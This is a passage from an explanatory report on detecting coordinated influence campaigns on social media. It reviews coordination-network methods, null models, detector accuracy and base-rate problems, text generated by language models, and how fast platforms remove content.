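The Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 shows why wide reach is not proof of influence either. People at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran accounts that posed as Americans, and many real users saw their posts. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election campaign and collected posts from the accounts those users followed. This let them compare users' potential exposure to the Russian accounts with later changes in their opinions.

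In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The most exposed users were mainly people who strongly identified as Republicans. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting behaviour.

This study is stronger evidence than a count of views or likes because it followed individual people over time. But the researchers didn't assign exposure at random, and they studied only one platform, so they couldn't rule out small effects or effects elsewhere. They also measured opinions and votes, not whether people repeated the Russian accounts' claims. A user might have reposted a claim after seeing it from several accounts without changing any of the views the survey measured.

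## What traces does coordinated seeding leave in a network?

AI companies can find an operation from what its operators ask a model to do. Outside researchers see only what accounts do in public, and a single fake account can look ordinary. So researchers compare accounts and look for actions that are more alike than chance would explain. They use these similarities to build a coordination network, in which a link means that two accounts behave alike, whether or not either follows the other.

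This method can find coordination of any kind, including spam and charity appeals. A campaign that depends on complex contagion should leave more specific traces, because it has to expose the same people to several sources. Researchers have tested only some of these traces.

### Building a coordination network

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general method that later studies still use. It starts with a guess about what independent people are unlikely to do, such as reposting the same obscure posts. Researchers then count how often each account took each action, such as reposting a particular post, using a hashtag, linking to a page or sharing an image. They usually leave out accounts with few actions because these provide too little evidence.

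A shared action means more if few other accounts took it. Researchers therefore give each action a weight that falls as it becomes more common. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use

ln(1 + N/n),

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that took the action. Among 10,000 accounts, a post that half of them reposted has a weight of 1.1, while a post that only ten reposted has a weight of 6.9.

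Each account now has a list of weighted actions, and researchers compare the lists. A common measure is cosine similarity. If x_j and y_j are the two accounts' values for action j, it equals

Σ x_j y_j / (√Σ x_j² × √Σ y_j²).

The similarity between two accounts is 0 if they have nothing in common and 1 if they took the same actions in the same proportions. Suppose two accounts each repost 20 posts and have eight in common. Without weights, their similarity is 8/20, or 0.4. With weights that favor rare posts, it is only 0.02 if half the population reposted the eight shared posts and each account's other twelve are rare. It is 0.96 if the shared posts are rare and half the population reposted the others.

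Researchers then need a null model to estimate how similar the accounts would be without coordination. One way to build it is to list each repost in a table, with the account in one column and the post in the other, and then shuffle the post column. Each account keeps its level of activity and each post keeps its popularity, but any agreement between accounts is now accidental. After many shuffles, researchers can see how often chance produces a similarity at least as high as the real one. Pacheco and colleagues suggested this for future work, and Silva and colleagues have since used an approximate version.

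Researchers then remove the links that chance could easily explain. Pacheco and colleagues had no null model, so in some cases they kept the most similar 0.5 per cent of pairs. This cut-off always leaves some links, even if nobody in the data coordinated.

The last step is to find clusters. The simplest method puts two accounts in the same group if a chain of links connects them. Pacheco and colleagues applied it to retweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in the Syrian civil war, and highlighted two groups, one amplifying messages for the organisation and the other messages against it. A chain can join accounts that have nothing in common except a third account, so the researchers recommend inspecting each group by hand.

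### Eight shared reposts

Suppose that two accounts each repost 20 of the same 1,000 posts and have eight in common. If they choose independently and every post is equally likely, each of the first account's posts has a 2 per cent chance of being among the second's. They should therefore share 0.4 posts on average. The probability of sharing exactly eight is

C(20, 8) × C(980, 12) / C(1000, 20) ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰,

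or about 6 in 10 billion. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b posts from a. The numerator counts the ways in which the second account can pick eight of the first account's posts and twelve others, and the denominator counts all the ways in which it can pick 20. A proper test also includes overlaps larger than eight, but they raise the figure only to 5.8 in 10 billion.

In practice, researchers compare every account with every other. With 10,000 accounts there are about 50 million pairs, and some of them will have a large overlap by chance. The overlap between these two accounts would therefore prove coordination only if a researcher had picked them in advance.

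| Posts in common | Chance for one pair | Pairs expected by chance among 10,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 1 in 2,200 | 23,000 |
| 5 or more | 1 in 42,000 | 1,200 |
| 6 or more | 1 in 1.1 million | 46 |
| 7 or more | 1 in 38 million | 1.3 |
| 8 or more | 1 in 1.7 billion | 0.03 |

Four shared posts would look suspicious if a researcher checked only one pair of accounts, but they are worthless as evidence in a search of this size. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5 per cent, the researcher needs odds of at least a billion to one against a chance overlap for each pair. Eight shared posts is the smallest overlap that meets this threshold. With 1.5 million equally active accounts, however, about 650 pairs would share eight or more posts by chance.

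Popular posts weaken the evidence much more. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 posts are popular, and each account takes 15 of its 20 reposts from those and five from the rest. Two independent accounts then share about 4.5 posts on average, and about one pair in 40 shares at least eight. Among 10,000 accounts, more than a million pairs would overlap this much without coordinating. More active accounts also share more posts by chance. Two independent accounts that each repost 200 of the 1,000 posts should have about 40 in common.

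Shuffling adjusts for both popularity and activity, but it can still mislead. It treats everyone as having the same tastes, so two supporters of the same football club may look coordinated. It can also hide an operation. If 500 fake accounts repost the same message, they make it popular, which raises the rate of sharing predicted by the null model and makes their own reposts look less unusual.

### Combining several kinds of action

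Identical text used to be one of the easiest signs of coordination to find, but language models can now reword a message for every account. Pacheco and colleagues anticipated this in 2020, when GPT-2 was current. They guessed that reworded posts would still carry the same hashtags, so they looked for accounts that used an identical sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. They found 1,809 in tweets from around the 2018 American midterm elections. The largest group on the day they examined most closely had 404 members, all posting through an app that tweeted at President Trump about gun deaths.

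Later studies combine several kinds of action. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, compared accounts by whom they retweeted and by the hashtags, links, words and images they used. For each kind of action, they kept only the most similar 0.001 per cent of pairs, then merged the five resulting networks. From 4.5 million tweets, they found 11 groups containing 541 accounts in total.

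Merging the networks in this way finds pairs that are extremely alike in one respect, but adding up the evidence can also find pairs that are moderately alike in several. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) show in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* that if M kinds of action give independent and equally strong evidence, the signal needed from each falls by a factor of √M. With four kinds, each signal can be half as strong. This is because the evidence of coordination grows in proportion to M, while random noise grows only in proportion to √M.

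Real operations provide less evidence to combine for each pair of accounts. In the 26 known operations that Iannucci and colleagues examined, the average pair with any shared activity could be compared on only 1.34 of seven kinds of action. Elmas and colleagues found no pair linked by more than one kind of action. Combining evidence about pairs helps little if an operator gives different accounts different jobs.

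None of these methods can tell deception from open organising. Elmas and colleagues found one group that had copied a message from a Quaker lobbying organisation's ceasefire campaign, although they suspected that some bots had also taken part. Another group mostly retweeted accounts belonging to the Ahmadiyya Muslim community. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, point out that people also align spontaneously when they react to the same event. They recommend gathering evidence about the content, the accounts and whether anyone has disclosed the campaign, because intent is usually impossible to observe directly.

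### Several sources in a short time

Someone with a threshold of two has to notice the second source before forgetting the first. A campaign that relies on complex contagion is therefore likely to post a claim within a short time from several accounts that reach many of the same people.

Researchers have used the timing of accounts' activity to look for coordination. Pacheco and colleagues divided tweets about cryptocurrencies into 30-minute intervals and linked accounts that repeatedly posted in the same intervals. Accounts in some of the resulting clusters were apparently trying to push up the price of a coin before selling it, but other clusters contained ordinary spam and advertising. For each item that two accounts shared, Iannucci and colleagues measured the average gap between one account's action and the other's next one, then compared it with the gaps in randomised data. This method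 avoids having to choose a fixed interval.

The result depends heavily on how the test randomises reposting times. Suppose two accounts share the same eight posts, each time within 30 minutes of each other. The chance of independent accounts doing this is about 8 in a trillion if they repost at random times of day, but 10 per cent if all reposts come within an hour of the original post. When Iannucci and colleagues allowed for the usual burst of reactions to each item, they could no longer measure any coordination in half of their networks, partly because many items had only two users, which left nobody else to compare them with.

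These studies did not test whether the accounts reached the same people. Suppose 20 seed accounts have 100 real followers each in a community of 10,000. If each account's followers are a random selection from the whole community, about 170 people follow two or more of the accounts. If they are a random selection from the same 500 people, about 465 do. Overlap on that scale would be a more specific sign of an attempt at social reinforcement than synchronised posting alone. But a local newspaper and a local politician also share followers, so researchers would have to compare the seeds with genuine accounts that serve the same community.

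### First posts with no visible source

Under a strict threshold, an account that repeats a claim before any of its contacts is either a seed or run by someone who heard the claim elsewhere. One such account can be enough to start a simple contagion, but a complex contagion needs several, and if there are only a few, they must be close together. The trace to look for is therefore a handful of unexplained first posts in one neighbourhood of the network.

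This can also happen by chance. Suppose each member of a community of 200 has a 0.1 per cent chance of hearing a claim elsewhere and posting it that day. Three or more members will do so in only about one in 900 such communities, but a platform with 10,000 of them would have about 11 cases on average. A radio report of the claim could produce far more.

No study discussed here has tested this trace on a known operation. Andres and colleagues came closest with their work on the French yellow-vest hashtags, but their methods gave widely different estimates of how many adoptions were spontaneous. A more basic problem is that outside researchers can't see which posts each user saw. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, report that at least half of X's For You feed comes from accounts the user doesn't follow, so someone who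 seems to have had no earlier exposure may have seen the claim there. Only the platform's viewing records could rule this out, and even those miss exposure through conversations and other apps.

### Links inside and outside the group

Investigators might also expect seed accounts to be more tightly linked to one another than to their audience. This would result more from the difficulty of winning real followers than from complex contagion. If 20 fake accounts all follow one another, they have 190 links among themselves. If each also has two real followers, that adds 40 outside links, and 83 per cent of all their links are internal. With 100 real followers each, only 9 per cent are internal. The trace is therefore strongest in campaigns with few real followers, which have little chance of spreading.

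The models predict only that seeds will be closer together than accounts picked at random. On the clustered ring of 10,000 people with 20 contacts each, four adjacent seeds have six links to one another and 68 to other people. They form a tight group, but most of their links lead outside it, as they must for the seeds to convert anyone.

The evidence on follower links is limited. The political bots that Keijzer and Mäs mention fit the pattern of close links, but so do the first users of political hashtags in the study by Romero and colleagues, who were unusually closely linked. Complex contagion predicts a close-knit group of early adopters whether or not an operator is involved.

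Coordination networks are a poor substitute for follower links. Elmas and colleagues found that in their smaller groups, those with 6 to 11 accounts, nearly every account was linked to nearly every other. But those links represent similar behaviour, and accounts that all paste the same text will be similar even if none of them follows another. Density doesn't prove coordination either. Iannucci and colleagues found groups significantly denser than chance in almost every network they examined, including many in which the densest group was not the known operation.

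### Where the spread stops

A complex contagion should stop abruptly if it has too few seeds or no wide bridge out of its community. If a claim never spreads beyond the operator's accounts, the seeding has failed and no contagion has begun. If most of the real people in one community accept the claim but almost nobody outside it does, complex contagion is a plausible explanation.

Elmas and colleagues come closest to testing this. For each account that a group amplified, they calculated the share of its retweets that came from the group, which they call coordination reliance. They conclude that the amplified accounts generally received little engagement from outsiders. But the share was only 29 per cent for an Indian fact-checking organisation, 21 per cent for an account affiliated with the Islamist movement Hizb ut-Tahrir, and 6 per cent for an Indonesian news aggregator. The group that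 amplified the aggregator also retweeted a post falsely claiming that an Israeli hostage had turned up alive in a Gaza hospital, but it supplied just 44 of that post's 691 retweets.

The measure is a limited test of spread. Some accounts outside a group may belong to the same operator, because Elmas and colleagues kept only the most similar pairs. The real users among them may also have found the post without the group's help. To show that the group caused the spread, researchers would need to know who retweeted first and what the others had seen.

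A simple contagion can also stop near its seeds if each exposure persuades very few people. Simple and complex contagion differ in how people at the edge of the spread respond to a second source. If people need two sources, those with one should almost never adopt, while those with two should adopt readily. If exposures work independently, a second source should add no more than the first. No study discussed here has made this comparison at the edge of an uncovered operation, and one that did would also have to account for homophily.

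### Why the shape of a cascade is weak evidence

Researchers often draw the spread of a post as a tree, called a cascade, with the original post at the root and a branch for every repost. The cascade's depth is the length of the longest chain of reposts, and its breadth is the largest number of reposts at any one level. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* also uses structural virality, the average distance between pairs of posts in the tree. If campaigns produced trees with a distinctive shape, platforms could look for that shape without reading the posts.

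In a well-known 2018 study of Twitter, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral reported that false stories spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, reanalysed the data and found that the differences in shape almost vanished when they compared cascades of the same size. Stanford University's *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) gives the example of one true and one false story that each reached 100 people and could not be told apart by the shapes of their cascades.

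Size can create this illusion because large cascades tend to be deeper. Suppose that small cascades are three levels deep on average and large ones eight, for both true and false stories. If 10 per cent of true stories and 40 per cent of false ones have large cascades, the average depth is 3.5 levels for true stories and 5 for false ones. False stories then seem to spread differently, although their cascades are no deeper on average than those of true stories of the same size.

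Juul and Ugander argue that true and false news spread by similar mechanisms, but that false news is more infectious, meaning that each person who sees it is more likely to pass it on. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022), a later study of individual retweets, is compatible with this explanation. It found differences between true and false rumours even after controlling for cascade size.

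Cascades of the same size can still differ in shape. Juul and Ugander found such differences between videos, pictures, news and petitions after matching cascades by size. They didn't study coordinated campaigns, so their results don't rule out a distinctive shape for seeded posts. A test for one should compare seeded and ordinary cascades of equal size, because an operator with 500 accounts can make a cascade large without persuading anybody.

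The trees are also partly guesswork. Platforms such as X and Bluesky usually attribute every repost to the original author, so the raw data show a tree with only one level. To recover the chains, researchers have to guess which earlier repost each person saw, for instance by favouring recent reposts or accounts with many followers. DeVerna and colleagues tried different assumptions on more than 40,000 cascades from the 2018 study and got drastically different trees. In a separate Twitter dataset, they listed the most influential 5 per cent of accounts before and after reconstructing the chains, and only about 10 per cent of the accounts on either list were on both.

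Even a perfectly reconstructed tree would leave out the most important information about complex contagion, because a tree gives each repost exactly one parent. If someone reposts a claim because two friends have done so, the tree records only one of them, and the repost looks the same as if one friend had been enough.

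## How accurate are the detectors?

The best detectors find nearly all the accounts in some known operations and do worse than guessing on others. Researchers have tested them mostly on accounts that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021, so the scores may not apply to operations that Twitter missed or to newer ones that use language models.

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really belong to an operation, and recall is the share of the operation's accounts that the detector flags. If a detector flags 100 accounts, and 80 of them belong to an operation of 400, its precision is 80 per cent and its recall is 20 per cent. The F1 score combines the two:

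2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The F1 score here is only 0.32, because a high F1 requires both precision and recall to be high. Other detectors rank accounts by how suspicious they look. For these, researchers report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen operation account ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. The AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

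### High scores on old operations

Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, studied 49 million tweets from operations in six countries and from a control group of genuine users who had discussed similar topics at the same time. They first tested the usual method, which links only the most similar accounts. With the settings from earlier research, the average AUC ranged from 0.47 for similar text to 0.61 for shared links. Even after they tuned the settings using the labels, it was 0.52 for text and 0.72 for links.

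One reason is that a single kind of action rarely connects all the accounts in an operation. Shared links connected 94 per cent of the Russian accounts but only 44 per cent of the Cuban ones. Very fast retweets connected 34 per cent of the Russian accounts and 71 per cent of the Cuban ones.

Luceri and colleagues raised the average AUC to 0.83 by merging five networks of similar behaviour and ranking accounts by centrality, which is high for accounts that resemble many other well-connected accounts. They then trained a classifier on labelled accounts. With all the countries pooled, its precision was 0.95 and its recall 0.70, so about one in twenty of the accounts it flagged was genuine, and it missed three in ten operation accounts.

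The classifier had an advantage because its training data included other accounts from the same operations. In a harder test, Luceri and colleagues trained it on accounts active in earlier years and tested it on accounts that joined an operation later. Precision stayed close to perfect. But a new operator with different habits could still be harder to find.

### Combining evidence through a null model

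Silva and colleagues developed a method that needs no labelled accounts for training. They tested it on nine operations, using retweets, hashtags and links from 152,000 accounts, about 10,000 of which belonged to the operations.

For each pair of accounts and each kind of action, the method generates 100,000 random similarities between accounts that are as active as those two. If b of these are at least as high as the real similarity, the pair's p-value is

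(1 + b) / (1 + 100,000).

A low p-value means that chance rarely produces so much similarity. A fixed similarity cut-off would have treated two pairs of accounts in the Cuban data alike, because both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. But chance produced that much similarity less than 1 per cent of the time for the less active pair and more than 90 per cent of the time for the more active one.

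Each pair of accounts then has up to three p-values, one per kind of action. Silva and colleagues combined these by either keeping the smallest or multiplying them. Three p-values of 0.1 give 0.1 by the first rule and 0.001 by the second. To score an account, they used the result for its most suspicious partner, the product of the results for all its partners, its number of suspicious partners, or its centrality. The two rules and four scoring methods made eight variants.

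Multiplying at both stages worked best, with an average AUC of about 0.75. Most of the gain came from combining partners, and once the method did that, how it had combined retweets, hashtags and links made little difference.

| Operation | AUC of the best variant | Operation accounts scored | Genuine accounts scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 1 | 1.00 | 475 | 104 |
| Cuba | 0.97 | 428 | 1,505 |
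| Ecuador | 0.93 | 227 | 358 |
| UAE | 0.88 | 2,822 | 450 |
| Iran 3 | 0.76 | 173 | 113 |
| China 1 | 0.67 | 124 | 1,106 |
| Iran 4 | 0.63 | 227 | 283 |
| Iran 1 | 0.60 | 313 | 416 |
| Iran 6 | 0.34 | 148 | 700 |

An AUC of 0.34 means that a genuine account outranked an operation account about two times in three. Reversing the ranking would have worked better, but an investigator without labels could not have known that.

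The method can score only accounts with enough activity to compare, which were about half of the operation accounts and less than 4 per cent of the genuine ones. It also multiplies p-values across an account's partners, so a genuine account that overlaps slightly with many others can look very suspicious. For example, seventeen partners with p-values of 0.5 give a product below 0.00001. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the combined values are not true probabilities. They compared only their own eight variants, so the study doesn't show whether the method beats others.

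### Twenty methods, 26 operations

A wider comparison came from Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*. They tested 20 versions of existing and new methods on 26 labelled operations. In their own method, the link between two accounts has the weight

Σ e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1).

The sum covers each time both accounts acted on the same item, such as a hashtag. Δt is the time between their actions and n is the number of accounts that used the item. If two accounts use a hashtag at the same moment, this adds 1 to the weight of their connection if nobody else used it, but only 0.01 if 101 accounts used it in total. β, which is set separately for each kind of action, determines how quickly the weight falls as the delay grows. The method then keeps hashtags, retweets, mentions and links in separate layers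 and searches for clusters of accounts across all four.

The main measure was weighted precision, which is roughly the average purity of the clusters that contain the operation's accounts. Suppose one cluster has 45 operation accounts among 50 members and another has 10 among 100. The first is 90 per cent pure and the second 10 per cent, so weighted precision is (45 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1) / 55, or about 0.75.

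On this measure, the multilayer method had the best average rank, 3.12 out of 20. A much simpler method, which links accounts that mention the same user within five minutes of each other, averaged 3.38. It did better than the multilayer method across all six measures together, with an average rank of 4.74 compared with 5.10. The extra layers mainly protect against choosing the wrong kind of action. For example, a method that relied on shared retweets failed on the Iranian campaigns. But the multilayer method's best clusters were usually pure and small, so they missed much of the operation.

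None of the 20 methods had a median F1 above 0.39. That figure overstates their practical accuracy, because it comes from whichever cluster best matched the labels, and an investigator would not know which cluster that was. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci and colleagues later reached a median F1 of 0.62 using reposts, but they gave the method the number of accounts to look for. When they pooled all kinds of action, its median precision was between 4 and 22 per cent, depending on the null model.

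### How small a group can a detector find?

The same 2026 paper calculates how strong the evidence must be for detection to be possible. It gives each pair of accounts a score of −ln(p) − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. A pair with a p-value of 5 per cent scores about 2. The average score an operation's pairs need to be detectable depends on the operation's size. The figures below come from applying the paper's formulas to a population of 10,000.

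| Accounts in the operation | No method is reliable below | Known fast methods work above |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Between the two limits, an exhaustive search might find the group, but it would take far too long on a large network. The calculation assumes a single group whose members all behave alike, so it is only a rough guide to real operations. But it fits the test results. The median F1 was at most 0.04 where the theory predicted that detection would be hard or impossible.

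The average score in the real operations ranged from 0.37 to 3.43, depending on which timing patterns researchers attributed to chance in the null model. This choice can therefore affect whether a group of 100 is detectable.

These limits matter for complex contagion because a campaign may need few seeds. To detect the 13 scattered seeds in the earlier example, fast methods would need an average score of about 8, or p-values of around 1 in 10,000 for typical pairs. Investigators could easily miss coordination among so few accounts unless they have other evidence.

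### Finding what Twitter had already found

Suppose an operation has 200 accounts and Twitter removes 100 of them. A detector that finds 90 of the removed accounts and 10 of the others has a measured recall of 90 per cent, but its real recall is 50 per cent. If the control group includes accounts that Twitter missed, correctly flagging them counts as an error.

Twitter did not fully explain how it identified the accounts. If it relied on shared links or synchronised posting, a detector that uses the same traces will do well on the accounts Twitter removed and may do badly on the rest. Twitter's labels also show only that an account belonged to an operation, not which other accounts it worked with.

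Detectors may also pick up differences in how researchers collected the data. Researchers have the full posting history of each operation account but at most 100 posts from each genuine user in the control group, chosen by the operation's dates and hashtags. Iannucci and colleagues found that the crudest null models, which ignore daily rhythms and bursts of interest in an item, recovered the operations best. Either the operators made little effort to blend in, or the sampling made their accounts look unusual.

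Suitable controls can overturn a finding. Iannucci and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Valeria Pantè and others, which re-examined claims that different states had coordinated their operations on Twitter. The statistical evidence for coordination between states disappeared once the researchers included genuine users for comparison.

### When most flagged accounts are genuine

A detector can make few mistakes per account and still flag mostly genuine users. Let π be the share of accounts that belong to an operation, r the detector's recall and f its false-positive rate, meaning the share of genuine accounts it flags. Then

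precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a detector has a recall of 70 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The first two rows below use the numbers of accounts in two of the datasets from *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026). The third is for a hypothetical platform where one account in a thousand belongs to an operation.

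| Population | Operation accounts | Genuine accounts | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt and UAE | 224 | 242 | 157 | 2 | 98 per cent |
| Russia 4 | 20 | 25,550 | 14 | 256 | 5 per cent |
| Whole platform | 1,000 | 999,000 | 700 | 9,990 | 7 per cent |

Across the whole platform, the detector flags about 14 genuine users for every operation account. For even half of the accounts it flags to be operation accounts, its false-positive rate would need to be about 0.07 per cent.

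The classifier by Luceri and colleagues would also be less precise on the hypothetical platform. Its test precision of 0.95 and recall of 0.70 imply a false-positive rate of roughly 0.2 per cent, if the test covered every account in their dataset. At that rate, only about a quarter of its flags on the platform would be correct.

A second check can greatly improve precision. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, both checks would flag 490 operation accounts and about 100 genuine ones, for a precision of 83 per cent. But mistakes are often not independent. Two supporters of the same party may share hashtags, links and reposts for the same innocent reason, so each new check repeats the error.

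### Fans, activists and news sharers

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) analysed 793,000 videos about the 2024 American election, posted by 238,000 users in August and September. One test for coordination linked users who made video replies to the same people, and it repeatedly picked out a cluster of very active political users. Their profiles openly supported one side, and they often answered comments from opponents. The researchers found no synchronised posting, repeated scripts or shared profile details. These users appeared to be committed partisans who had joined the same arguments.

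Duets and Stitches, in which users combine their own video with someone else's, produced no suspicious clusters either. Many people use them to criticise the same politician or respond to the same popular clip.

Detectors that rely on timing can mistake ordinary news sharing for coordination. On Telegram, where channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's posts, fast reactions are normal. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels covering the Israel–Gaza and Israel–Iran conflicts. Among forwards of posts from other channels in the collection, half came within about two hours of the original and one in ten within about two minutes. During a war, many channels may forward the same report almost at once simply because it is important.

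False alarms may also be more common for one side of a dispute. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested a detector that compares the meaning of messages and found that its false-positive rate varied with the channels' political perspective. A platform that acted on the results automatically could therefore silence genuine supporters of one side more often than those of another, even if the overall error rate looked acceptable.

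### When a language model writes the posts

Twitter removed the labelled operations before ChatGPT existed, which means researchers can't use them to test how well detectors work when a language model varies the wording of posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore used a language model to write campaigns and inserted them into their real Telegram data, so they knew which messages belonged to each campaign.

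Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting failed once the campaigns became more varied. Comparing the meaning of messages across languages found the most active campaigns, including some that posted in more than one language, but missed the quiet ones. This is good evidence that rewording alone doesn't hide a large campaign. The evidence is weaker for real operators, whose campaigns may differ from the ones the researchers designed.

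Antonakaki and Ioannidis also used language models to simulate the Telegram channels, and every detector failed in the simulation. The simulated background messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, so the campaigns didn't stand out. Researchers therefore can't yet use simulated conversations in place of real ones in these tests.

Detectors on Twitter may lose less accuracy than it seems if similar text stops being a useful clue. Similar text was the weakest of the five traces that Luceri and colleagues tested in 2023, and all the accounts in that study predate modern chatbots. Reposts and links worked better, and neither depends on how an account words its own posts.

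The TikTok accounts also left traces other than wording. In August 2024, one group of 68 accounts used identical sequences of hashtags, had usernames that began with the same candidate's name, and posted within minutes of one another. More than a third of their videos had AI-generated voices, of nine kinds. Comparing video transcripts revealed no convincing groups. Nobody had labelled these accounts, so the researchers inspected the clusters by hand and could report suspicious groups but not precision or recall.

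Behaviour over time may also help identify bots. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compares 1,140 AI-driven bots with 1,140 human accounts. Individual bots could look normal, but as a group they posted and interacted in very similar ways. The differences were smaller for some operations in the older Twitter data, and according to the paper, some campaigns employ real people. Finding bots in a sample where they make up half the accounts is also far easier than searching a whole platform.

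AI companies can sometimes connect posts that have no publicly visible link. In the Fish Food case, OpenAI could connect tweets on six accounts even if they didn't resemble one another, because it could see the prompt behind them. A company can also find such a prompt before anyone publishes the results. But the prompt alone may be ambiguous, since a charity's press officer might also ask for seven versions of a tweet. To tell the difference, the company has to find out who posts the tweets and under what names.

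### What outside researchers can no longer see

Tweets used to show the name of the app that posted them, which gave researchers a clue that didn't depend on text. Pote and colleagues examined these names for 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. They found 48 apps whose names began with "erased", used across 12 seemingly unrelated campaigns. They suspect that a commercial service rented the apps to different operators, but they couldn't confirm this because the apps are no longer accessible.

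They then tested whether app use improved detection in the 26 labelled operations. Their method already compared hashtags, links, retweeted posts, retweeted users and posting times. Adding apps raised the median AUC from 0.56 to 0.64 and helped in every campaign except the Cuban one. The gain is modest and 0.64 is still a weak score, but the gain would probably remain if different people or an AI wrote the posts.

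Outside researchers can't use this clue on new campaigns, because X has removed the app information from the data it provides. X has also made that data extremely expensive and no longer offers its archive of removed accounts. TikTok's research interface gave Luceri and colleagues too little information to study reposts, and Telegram publishes no data on the accounts it removes.

As a result, researchers keep testing new detectors on the same few dozen old operations. They can improve their scores without learning whether the detectors would find a campaign running now. Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided part of this problem by inserting artificial campaigns into real data, but this method can't show how real operators have changed since 2021.

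## What can platforms do about a suspected campaign?

A platform that suspects a campaign can remove accounts, show their posts to fewer people, or tell users that several accounts seem to have one operator. If the message spreads by complex contagion, these measures can work well before it reaches critical mass and may do very little afterwards. But a platform has the least evidence at the start, when a genuine movement can look much like a campaign.

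### Before and after critical mass

In the earlier community of 10,000 people with 20 contacts each, about 13 scattered seeds are enough for a message to spread widely if everyone needs two sources. Suppose an operator has 15. If the platform removes five of them before they post, the other ten win over only about four people. If the platform waits, removing all 15 can still fail because the people they have already won over may be enough to keep the message spreading.

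| When the platform removes all 15 seeds | Real adopters left | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Before they post | 0 | No spread |
| After 3 rounds | About 10 | Spread stops at about 11 people |
| After 8 rounds | About 21 | Could go either way |
| After 13 rounds | About 90 | Nearly everyone adopts |

The 21 adopters left after eight rounds have already persuaded most of the contacts they share, so they can spread the campaign only about as well as 15 new seeds. The 90 left after thirteen rounds are far past the bottleneck and can keep spreading it without the operator. These figures assume that people stop counting a source once its account disappears. If they remember what it posted, removing the account has even less effect.

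Late removal can work better if adopters sometimes change their minds. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, divide the population into people who always act, people who might join and people who never will. If the first two groups make up shares a and c of the population, the share acting in the next round is

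r(t + 1) = a + c × F(r(t)),

where F(r) is the share of the undecided who join when a share r is already acting.

Suppose everyone has about ten contacts on a random network, and undecided people act only while more than half of their contacts do. If nobody refuses, the formula gives a tipping point at a committed minority of about 25 per cent. Once the behaviour has spread, it survives even if the whole minority leaves, because almost everyone's remaining contacts are still acting. But if a quarter of people would never join, the behaviour collapses when the minority leaves. Removing seeds late may therefore still help against a claim that many people reject, but not against one that nearly everyone is willing to accept. Where adoption is permanent, as in the model in *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026), prevention is the only option.

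### How fast removal has to be

*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how long illegal posts stayed online in 2024, using records that platforms must submit to the EU. The estimated average was 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. The researchers left out X because its records looked suspicious.

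Researchers simulated the spread of illegal posts among about 10,000 accounts. Each post had the same chance of being removed at any moment, so its chance of surviving for t days was e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average delay before removal in days. When the average delay was below nine hours, removal cut both the amount of illegal content in feeds and the number of people who saw any by about 95 to 100 per cent. With an average delay of one day, it cut the number of people reached by only about 60 per cent. Beyond 46 days, it made practically no difference to the amount of illegal content in feeds.

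Those numbers don't carry over directly to influence operations. The simulation gave no extra weight to exposure from a second source, and a complex contagion that starts slowly may leave a platform more time to act. The audit is more useful for showing where the delay arises. Platforms report that they usually act within 24 hours of a notification, so illegal posts probably spend most of their time online before anyone reports or detects them. A stricter deadline for answering reports would not shorten that period.

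Truong and colleagues recommend immediate removal only in obvious cases, because hurried decisions also take down lawful posts. Otherwise, a platform can make posts less visible while it investigates. This should work especially well against complex contagion. Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of seeing each of two seed accounts, and the platform cuts that to 5 per cent. The chance of seeing at least one falls from 36 to about 10 per cent, but the chance of seeing both falls from 4 to 0.25 per cent. The platform can restore the posts' visibility if it was wrong, although a topical message may no longer be relevant by then.

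### Did the coordinated accounts carry the message?

Removing accounts achieves little if they did little to spread the message. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) presents two ways to estimate, after the event, how much the accounts contributed to the spread.

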